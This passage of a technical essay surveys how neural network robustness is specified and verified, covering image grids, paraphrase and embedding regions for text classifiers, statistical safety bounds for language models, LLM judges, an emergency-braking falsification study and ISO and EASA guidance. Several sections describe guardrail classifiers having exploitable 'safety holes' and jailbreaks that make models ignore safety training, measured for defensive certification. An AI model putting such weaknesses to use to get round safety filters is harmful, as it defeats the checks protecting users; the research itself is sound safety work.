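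The proposal's accompanying experiment was tiny. White pixels on a black grid represented obstacles, and a network with two hidden layers had to raise an alarm if any obstacle was in the lower half. The solver z3 proved that the network never missed such an obstacle, taking 0.04 seconds for a grid of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. None of the three other solvers finished the largest case within an hour.

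Girard-Satabin and colleagues put the number of possible 7 by 7 images at 19,650, which counts only those with at most three obstacles. A computer could run the network on all of these almost instantly, so a proof about them would have little value. However, the constraint given to the solver requires only that each pixel be black or white. That allows 2⁴⁹ images, more than 500 trillion, and a proof is the only practical way to check that many.

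The researchers described the simulator's possible images by hand instead of including the simulator itself in the proof. This was easy for a grid of black and white pixels. For a driving simulator, s could contain thousands or millions of variables, and a verifier would need a mathematical description of how the program turns them into pixels, including shadows, hidden objects and any random effects. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left this for later work. With CAISAR, a newer platform from the same French research institute, someone still has to supply the renderer in a form that a verifier can analyse.

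## Text and language models: changed words and unchanged meaning

A sentence can change only by whole characters or words, so text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Even a tiny change can reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding two letters to "The drug is safe for children" gives "The drug is unsafe for children". "Kids can take this medicine without harm" means the same as the original but shares no words with it.

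Counting edits ranks these two sentences in the wrong order. The rewording is 11 characters longer than the original, so it is at least 11 edits away, while the reversal is two edits away. Any specification that allows enough edits to cover the rewording therefore also covers the reversal.

### Edits, substitutions and embedding balls

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the 29-character sentence about the drug has roughly 1,600 neighbours at distance one. A computer can run a classifier on all of them, and if the label never changes, this proves that the classifier is robust to every single-character edit of that sentence. The number of neighbours grows quickly with distance and exceeds a million at distance two.

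*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids this enumeration for convolutional text classifiers by bounding how much one edit can change the scores. If one edit can reduce the winning class's lead by at most K, d edits cannot change the label when the lead exceeds d × K. Modern language models add a complication because a tokenizer groups the characters into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so changing one letter can replace several tokens.

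The chain argument against the obvious definition of global robustness also applies to text. A series of single-character edits can turn any text into any other, so a classifier whose label never changes under a single edit must give every text the same label.

Another option is a fixed list of allowed substitutions, such as "harmless" for "safe" and "kids" for "children". With five choices for each word, a six-word sentence has 15,625 versions and a 30-word text has about 10²¹. Verifiers therefore usually enclose the vectors for the allowed words at each position in a box and compute bounds for the whole box. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) survey this work in *NLP Verification* and note that even replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. A substitution list also can't produce the full rewording in the example, because the rewording has a different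 structure.

An embedding is a function that turns each token or a whole sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). A specification can then use an ordinary norm ball around the vector. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses this approach with zonotopes to prove robustness for small text classifiers. It leaves out BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, because verifying it would take too much computation.

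### Paraphrases without a renderer

A semantic specification replaces the ball with a set P(x) of texts that mean the same as x:

for every x′ in P(x), f(x′) ≈ f(x).

No renderer exists for text, because there is no agreed list of meanings to start from and no function that produces every way of expressing a given meaning. There is also no agreed test of whether two texts mean the same thing. Casadio and colleagues doubt that an exact test is possible, since the answer can depend on the reader and the context. In practice, P(x) consists of whatever texts a program or person has produced.

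The right set also depends on the task. A filter that detects medical claims should treat "safe" and "unsafe" in the example alike, but a filter that detects false claims must distinguish them. Casadio and colleagues encountered this with two datasets, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. Adding "not" to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" leaves it a question about the chatbot's identity. They didn't add negations to the medical queries, because "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be a request for medical help.

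### The embedding gap

Every sentence has an embedding, but most vectors are not the embedding of any sentence. This mismatch, called the embedding gap, also occurs outside language. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. A verifier that checks the whole range from 0 to 1 also covers 0.97, which has no meaning. Restricting the check to the two valid values solves the problem, but each such either-or condition makes verification require much more computation.

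A correct proof about a region of embedding space may cover no sentence except the one at the region's centre. Or the region may contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?". One result was a question about whether the reader enjoys conversation. If that sentence lies in a region where a classifier provably answers "asks about being a robot", the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it.

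### Regions built from real sentences

To reduce the gap, Casadio and colleagues build each region from sentences. They take a sentence from the dataset and create variants by adding typos, changing words or having a language model rephrase it. They embed the sentence and its variants, then enclose the vectors in a box. A verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the same label throughout the box. The proof does not cover the embedding model, which is far larger than the classifier.

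The box is rotated to fit the vectors closely. If three variants had the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), an upright box around them would have an area of 4 and would contain (0, 2), which might be the embedding of an unrelated sentence. A box turned by 45 degrees would shrink to the line segment joining the three points.

The next table compares these boxes with cubes of a fixed size, using a classifier with ordinary training and ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

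| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new variants inside a region | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: new variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

(The boxes enclose word-level variants of the robot questions and rephrasings of the medical queries. The shares of new variants count all regions, proved or not.)

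Many of the small cubes can be proved, but the proofs apply to almost no new sentences. The medical boxes have on average about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet ERAN proved ten times as many of them, so the shape and position of a region matter as well as its size. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved more of the boxes than ERAN, 11.69% for the robot questions and 61.57% for the medical queries. Training the classifiers on the worst points in such boxes raised these shares to 45.12% and 82.24%.

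In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only variants inside proved boxes. For the best classifiers, these made up 21.65% of the variants of robot questions and 70.6% of the variants of medical queries. The percentages probably overstate how well the proofs cover new sentences, because the test variants may be the same ones used to draw the boxes. The paper describes both in the same terms, and a variant used to draw a box lies inside it by construction. If they are the same, the share of variants covered would mostly reflect the share of boxes proved, which was 73.47% for the medical queries.

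Two people rated 290 of the variants for whether they kept their meaning. One judged that 78% of Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions kept their label, and the other judged that 70% did. The raters' agreement on labels was poor, partly because it is unclear which questions oblige a chatbot to disclose what it is. Vicuna also turned "Hair loss!" into mock-Shakespearean exclamations about baldness.

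Casadio and colleagues also tried filtering the variants by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept variants that scored above 0.6 against the original. With the embedding model that filtered most strictly overall, 99.24% of the word-level variants of the robot questions passed. One of the six types of word-level change was adding a negation, so if each type made up a sixth of the variants, at least 95% of the negated questions passed. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) nevertheless takes similarities of 64% to 72% as evidence that paraphrases of mathematical statements kept their meaning.

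Casadio and colleagues propose checking the finished regions by measuring the embedding error, the share of regions that contain a sentence from another class. They found at most three such regions among the 3,400 for robot questions and none for medical queries. But the test covered only variants of sentences that started in the other class, so it couldn't detect a robot question whose rephrasing had become a different question. The raters found many of these.

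The safeNLP benchmark in the yearly verification competition comes from this work, and Ladner and colleagues still include it in the 2026 edition. A solved instance is therefore a result about a box of vectors, and how many sentences the box covers has to be measured separately.

### Regions inside a guardrail model

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply the same idea to much larger models by defining the region near the end of the network. They trained guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful text, from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting vectors in the last hidden layer. After that layer, the classifier only computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability, so finding the lowest score in a box takes one short calculation.

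In every configuration, the box contained a vector that the classifier would label harmless. Kezins and colleagues call these vectors safety holes, but they can't convert them back into text. A two-dimensional example shows why such a vector may not correspond to any text. Suppose the classifier flags any vector whose score, 2x₁ − x₂, is above 0, and two toxic texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 3). Their scores are 2 and 1, so the classifier flags both. The axis-aligned box around them also contains (1, 3), which has a score of −1. The lowest score on the line between the two texts is 1, so the counterexample exists only because the box includes points off that line.

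For Llama-3.1-8B, a single box around the vectors for 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of those for 100 others, so even a successful proof would have covered few new texts. Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the vectors and calculated how much of the curves lies above the classifier's threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These figures are exact for the fitted curves but come with no stated confidence for the texts people will write.

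### Guarantees from samples

Most recent guarantees for models that generate answers are statistical. They usually rely on the Clopper–Pearson interval, which bounds the true failure rate using the number of failures in a random sample. If 300 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, or below about 1.5% with 99% confidence. As with random pairs of inputs, these bounds hold only for the distribution from which the prompts were drawn.

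An average-case guarantee of this kind is weaker than local or global robustness. A global proof implies a failure rate of zero for every distribution over its domain. A failure rate of 1% does not guarantee correct behavior on any particular prompt, and an attacker who finds one failing prompt can send it every time. However, sampling can be combined with local proofs, as in certified accuracy for images.

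*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two approaches. It calculates deterministic bounds on the model's risk for each sampled prompt, and counts the prompt as safe if the bounds are inconclusive. The results cover five models and 300 prompts per task. For every model, at least 42% of prompts from an adversarial distribution about privacy were risky, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% lowered these minimum percentages by one or two points. The results guarantee a minimum rate of risky prompts, but they don't show that the models are safe on the remaining prompts.

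*Lumos* (2025) instead keeps the request fixed and samples 50 jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. It reports bounds on the probability of a safe response for each of ten requests. For the first request, the probability is between 0.60 and 1 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and between 0.79 and 1 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so these bounds can't establish which model is safer or whether either ever fails. For the fifth, the probability is at most 0.56 for Llama and 0.21 for Qwen.

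A model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that an answer to one prompt is harmful. Ordinary sampling with 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals usually gives a lower bound of zero, because a well-trained model produces harmful answers too rarely for them to appear in the sample. The paper's method therefore steers the search towards harmful answers to obtain a higher lower bound that is still valid. The bound applies only to the exact wording of the prompt, so a paraphrase could have a higher probability of a harmful answer.

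*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to local robustness. It applies smoothing, the method *TSS* used for images, to 50 harmful prompts, drawing a million random samples for each. Each certificate guarantees with 99% confidence that the smoothed system still detects the prompt as harmful after token changes within a limit, or after a suffix is added. On average, then, at most 0.5 of the 50 would be wrong.

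Apart from this sampling error, each certificate covers every allowed change, not just typical ones. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. The allowed changes are syntactic, so the certificates don't cover a reworded prompt that exceeds the limit.

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) present certificates that limit the probability that a model built for a narrow purpose, such as customer support, produces text outside its domain. The bound is meant to hold even when an attacker chooses the prompt. This makes it closer to a global guarantee than a failure rate estimated from samples, but it does not guarantee that similar prompts get similar answers.

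Research on paraphrases has mostly measured robustness without guaranteeing it. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually answer reworded questions more consistently, though gaps remain. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a guarantee using conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, averaged over inputs. The guarantee assumes that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of texts as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasing programs can violate this assumption, so the paper also proves that if the distributions differ by at most ε on average, the probability that the set contains the right answer falls by at most a multiple of ε.

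### When a language model judges the meaning

Researchers often use another language model to decide which paraphrases are valid. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), one model rewrites an answer, a model acting as judge removes rewordings that changed the meaning, and a guard model should give all the remaining versions the same safety score. The objection is that the judge then becomes part of the specification. "Robust to paraphrase" means "robust to the rewordings this judge accepts", so replacing the judge changes the property.

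The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a rewording that changed the meaning, the guard model may appear to fail when it was right to change its score, but a person who reviews the failures can notice this. If the judge rejects a valid but unusual rewording, the text disappears from the test and nobody reviews it. This could make the guard model look more robust than it is, especially if the judge and the guard model misread the same texts.

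Judges can be tested on cases with a known answer. *FormInv* (2026) does this for mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can settle whether some paraphrases are faithful. One bad paraphrase states that a number divides a sum exactly when it divides each part, but 2 divides 1 + 1 without dividing 1. The judges rejected about 87.5% of 11 known bad paraphrases on average. At that rate, at least six of nine judges would reject a bad paraphrase 98.2% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but voting would not help if they all made the same mistakes.

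The voting rule can also change the result considerably. In *TheoremForge* (2026), seven models judged whether formal statements matched the original propositions. Of the statements written by Gemini-3-Pro, 36% passed if one judge's approval was enough, but only 16% passed if all seven had to approve.

Judges may still compare meaning better than distances between embeddings do. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether sentence embeddings can be used to identify the propositions a sentence contains. In a pilot with 48 sentences, five geometric methods failed, while a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another identified the propositions accurately.

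A judge can also have its own statistical guarantee. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) provides one for a fixed text generator, settings and distribution of prompts, which may include jailbreaks. Changing any of these requires recomputing the guarantee on a labelled sample from the new distribution. In a paraphrase test, this applies when a different model is used to write the paraphrases.

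## When a robustness proof matters to the system that uses the model

A robustness proof concerns the outputs of one component, but people usually worry about how the whole system behaves, such as whether a car will stop in time. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia and colleagues argue that research on adversarial examples is useful but not enough, because misclassifications differ in their consequences. Certified accuracy counts all misclassifications equally, but a braking system that briefly fails to recognise a car 150 metres ahead will probably do no harm, while the same mistake at 40 metres may cause a crash.

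Developers of devices with limited computing power can save resources by not making the network robust to kinds of adversarial input that can't make the system fail. To find out which inputs these are, they have to analyse the network together with the rest of the system.

### The emergency-braking study

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, did this for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car approaches a stationary vehicle, and the requirement is

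at every time t, dist(t) > 0,

where dist(t) is the distance between the two. The formula contains no pixels or labels, and it would be the same for a car without a neural network. (The study's opening example asks for a minimum distance of 5 metres, and Seshia and colleagues later use 2 metres, but the simulations tested only for collisions.)

The car's radar measures distances of up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and an image classifier, and switches to a warning mode when the classifier reports a vehicle. The researchers examined two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet. A camera image has 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values each, so there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images.

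To narrow the search, the researchers first replaced the network with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong. They ran simulations with each, using starting speeds of up to 40 miles per hour and starting distances of up to 60 metres.

| With the always-right classifier | With the always-wrong classifier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Collision | A better network can't help |
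| No collision | No collision | The network's mistakes don't matter |
| No collision | Collision | The outcome may depend on the network |

The starting conditions in the last row are the study's "region of uncertainty". This region contains no starting distances below 30 metres because the car doesn't use the classifier at those distances.

The middle row doesn't quite prove that the network is irrelevant. The simulations cover only a sample of speeds and distances. They also cover only the two extremes of classifier behavior, and some controllers might perform worse with a classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers than with one that is always wrong.

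The next step was to find pictures that the real networks misclassify. The researchers used pictures of one car on a desert road and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These three numbers form a small semantic feature space, and the program that composes the picture is the renderer. The researchers tested each network on pictures generated at 1,000 points from a lattice sequence, which fills the space more evenly than random points do. That is still only about ten points per dimension, so the search could miss a small region of failures between them.

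They interpolated between these points to get a simple approximation of each network that shows where its failures cluster. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise those in either lane, while Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes overall. On 300 random pictures, the approximations disagreed with AlexNet 8.7% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.3% of the time. They are accurate enough to suggest pictures worth simulating, but not to prove anything about the networks.

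Finally, the researchers simulated the complete system with AlexNet, using starting conditions from the region of uncertainty and pictures that the approximation had flagged. The tool Breach computed a score for each run. For this requirement, the score is the smallest distance in metres, and a negative score means a collision.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the car ahead | Score |
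|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left | 12.41 |

At 27 and 31 miles per hour, moving the car ahead to one side prevents the collision. A specification that counts these positions as similar would therefore expose a failure of semantic robustness that led to a collision in these runs. Other misclassifications were harmless. In three further runs, at 24, 25 and 28 miles per hour, the car stayed at least 7.40, 7.67 and 9.93 metres from the obstacle, respectively.

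### One mistake, two systems

Later accounts of the study illustrate it with two pictures that Inception-v3 misclassifies. One shows a vehicle too far away to be dangerous, and Seshia labels it "not of concern" in his 2021 talk. The other shows a nearby vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road, and he labels it "a real hazard". Seshia and colleagues describe this second case more cautiously as a potential cause of a safety violation.

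The measurements in the original study don't support calling the second picture a hazard. Dreossi and colleagues report one Inception-v3 error surrounded by correct answers, for a car 4.88 metres ahead and left of centre. This appears to be the same picture. At that distance the simulated car uses radar, so the classifier's answer makes no difference. The car collides at starting speeds from 4 to 40 miles per hour, as it would with a perfect classifier. Dreossi and colleagues present this as an example of a misclassification that doesn't affect the system.

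The picture would be a hazard for a car that relied on its camera at short range. The discrepancy therefore supports the general argument that a mistake's consequences depend on the system, although it undermines the example. AlexNet's failures at 40 to 56 metres are better evidence that a misclassification can cause a crash, because those simulations ended in collisions.

A second case study tested a small network that detects cows on the road, using a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The network was 95% accurate on held-out images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's sideways position (by up to 4 metres in either direction), its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. Most of the simulations they ran with pictures that the network had misclassified ended with the car hitting the cow.

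Seshia and colleagues later added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network with two different training objectives. Both retrained networks reached about 92% accuracy, but neither prevented the collisions in the difficult configurations. The car hit the obstacle at a lower speed, though, because it detected the obstacle and began to brake earlier. A yes-or-no requirement doesn't capture this improvement, but one that also limited the speed of impact would.

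### Why the system's requirement is easier to write

Seshia asks how anyone could specify "a car". As with pictures of dogs, an exact specification would have to settle every borderline case, such as toy cars and cars on billboards. Seshia and colleagues consider this very hard, and perhaps impossible, for any task that imitates human perception. The braking system as a whole is different, because engineers already describe it with speeds and distances. The 2018 survey gives its requirement as

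at every time, if the car is moving, its distance from every object exceeds Δ,

where Δ is the chosen safe distance. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends changing the problem. Seshia and colleagues propose to specify the whole system exactly, or at least a part of it that is large enough to specify, and to do without an exact specification for the network.

A precise requirement can still be incomplete. A car that never moves satisfies this one, and a car that brakes hard for every shadow might also satisfy it until another car hits it from behind. Engineers need further requirements to exclude such behaviour, but they can express these in speeds and distances too.

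Semantic properties of the network suit an analysis that starts from the system, because both use the same quantities. In the braking study, the region of uncertainty is a set of speeds and distances, and distance is also one of the three numbers that describe a picture. An engineer can therefore restrict the search to pictures of cars between 30 and 60 metres away. No value of ε under L∞ expresses that restriction. Semantic counterexamples are also easier to simulate over time. A car in the middle of the road stays there as the distance shrinks, but a pattern of pixel noise found for one picture has no obvious counterpart in the next.

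### Why component guarantees are still useful

A system-level result applies to one system. If the manufacturer replaced the 30-metre radar with one that reached only 3 metres, the mistake at 4.88 metres could matter, and someone would have to repeat the analysis. A robustness proof depends only on the network and the arithmetic it runs on, so a supplier can give the same proof to several manufacturers without knowing how their controllers work.

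The search in the braking study also doesn't produce a specification that a supplier could meet. Seshia and colleagues explain that the constraints they derive from the system's requirement only show where to look for counterexamples to the network's correct behavior. Dreossi and colleagues don't expect to prove the correctness of systems this complex. They suggest their framework could produce proofs if a verifier could handle the two simplified systems and a systematic method could cover the whole region of uncertainty, but they leave this for later work.

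For a very simple system, one can work out by hand what the network has to do. Suppose a car always travels at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second), brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and has to stop at least 2 metres from an obstacle. It needs 11.2² / (2 × 5) = 12.5 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 14.5 metres away. If the brakes engage at once and stay on until the car stops, it is enough for the network to answer "car" whenever a car is between 14.5 and 20 metres ahead, as long as the camera takes at least one picture in that stretch.

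Local semantic robustness can help to prove this. An engineer can check that the network answers correctly on 12 pictures, one for every half metre from 14.5 to 20 metres. If a verifier then proves that each answer stays the same when the distance changes by up to 0.25 metres, the answer is correct over the whole stretch. The proofs alone wouldn't show that the 12 answers are correct. The result covers one kind of car, on one road, in one light, and assumes that the renderer matches the camera.

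### Using a guarantee on a new input

When the system is running, images arrive without correct labels. What an engineer can infer from an earlier proof depends on the kind of robustness it established. The table below assumes the asymmetric confidence condition with threshold κ for the two global kinds.

| Proof | What follows for a new image | What the engineer has to assume | What the system has to monitor |
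|---|---|---|---|
| Local syntactic, at image x₀ | If it is within ε of x₀, it gets the same label as x₀ | The label of x₀ is correct and fits everything in the norm ball | The distance to x₀ |
| Local semantic, at scene s₀ | If it shows a scene similar to s₀, it gets the same label as R(s₀) | The label of R(s₀) is correct and fits all similar scenes, and the renderer matches the camera | The features of the scene |
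| Global syntactic | If the confidence exceeds κ, no change of up to ε alters the label | Noise or tampering changes the image by at most ε | The confidence, and whether the image is in the domain D |
| Global semantic | If the confidence exceeds κ, every similar scene gets the same label | The renderer matches the camera | The confidence, and whether the scene is in the semantic space S |

In the first two rows, the assumption about labels is needed only to conclude that the new label is correct. The global proofs don't support that conclusion.

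New images almost never fall inside norm balls already checked, so a system that relies on local syntactic robustness would have to run a verifier on each new image. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the verifier has 33 milliseconds for each. The 2025 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for a question about the ACAS Xu networks, which are much smaller.

To use a local semantic proof, the system has to check that the new scene resembles s₀. The check should use information from a source other than the network the proof covers. If the same network estimates the scene and classifies it, one error could both produce a wrong label and make the proof appear to apply. Radar can supply the distance, a light sensor the brightness, and a map the signs to expect.

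The global syntactic guarantee is the easiest to use, since the system only has to compare the confidence with κ and check that the input is in the domain. For ACAS Xu, the domain check is whether each of five numbers is within its range. For images, no comparably simple check separates meaningful pictures from static. If the confidence is too low, the system needs another way to act, such as slowing down.

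With a global semantic guarantee, the system can check whether its classifications are consistent over time. For example, a proof might cover changes in distance of up to half a metre, and a car might approach a sign from 40 metres to 39.5 metres. If the network classifies the sign with high confidence as "stop" in the first picture and "yield" in the second, at least one assumption must be false. The renderer may not match the camera, the scene may lie outside S, or something else in the scene may have changed. The system can detect that an assumption is false without having the correct label. The same test works in principle for global syntactic robustness, but pictures from a moving camera will rarely be within ε of each other.

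Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. A light sensor can check that the light is at least 20% of daylight, but no simple sensor can check that a simulator reproduces the reflections on a particular road. Seshia and colleagues recommend identifying assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee the system's requirement and can be checked efficiently while the system runs. Ideally these would be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee applies in more situations. But the weakest sufficient assumptions may be too hard to monitor, in which case engineers have to accept stronger ones. If a person shares control, the assumptions should also be understandable, so that the system can explain why it can no longer guarantee its requirement.

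### ISO/IEC 24029-2 and European aviation guidance

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the international standard on formal methods for this purpose. The British standards body BSI lists ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 as current. The standard distinguishes local from global robustness. Its definitions don't use the terms "syntactic" and "semantic", but its examples include both kinds. One example, in the introduction, is whether changing one arbitrary pixel can alter the label "car", which is a question of local syntactic robustness. Another example requires an image of a car to keep its label under rotations of up to 5 degrees. This is a local semantic specification because it limits an angle.

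The ISO/IEC standard describes global properties as holding over all possible inputs. ISO/IEC explains that engineers can specify these properties by giving valid ranges for inputs that are individually meaningful, as in aircraft collision avoidance, and that this is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no such meaning. The wording therefore covers global robustness for networks such as ACAS Xu, where syntactic and semantic robustness can coincide. It could also include global syntactic robustness for images, but it doesn't specify which pairs of images to compare. For global semantic robustness of an image classifier, an engineer would have to add a semantic feature space and a renderer.

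The standard also defines several more specific criteria. A classifier meets the stability criterion if it makes one particular decision for every input in a domain. An accurate classifier fails this test on a domain that contains both stop signs and yield signs, so the standard recommends the criterion for domains where the expected answer is known to be similar, such as a suitable norm ball or a set of pictures of one sign. The sensitivity criterion limits how much the output varies, and the standard describes it as especially suitable for networks that predict a number.

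A third criterion, reachability, is whether a system made up of the network and a model of its environment can reach a set of failure states, such as a collision between two aircraft. This is a system-level requirement, like the one in the braking study. According to the standard, it can express safety properties that go beyond a network's inputs and outputs.

An ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 defines stability more broadly, as the ability of an AI system to keep its output invariant when specified changes affect the input. The changes could be pixel noise or rotation, so whoever specifies them decides whether the property is syntactic or semantic. The definition also leaves open whether the property applies to one starting input or all of them.

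The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance for machine learning in aviation as a concept paper. Issue 02 covers Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, in which people and AI systems work together. In November 2025, EASA began to turn this work into regulation with proposal NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

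EASA's approach relies on learning assurance, a development process for machine-learning components. EASA started the MLEAP project to recommend methods and tools for meeting the process's requirements. Developers have to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the component should work. For a camera that looks for runways, this might include ranges of altitude, visibility and approach angle. The domain can serve as the semantic space S in a global specification, or help to determine the set of images D. A specification also needs a measure of similarity between inputs and a limit on how much the output may change, so the domain alone doesn't determine which of the four kinds of robustness to use.
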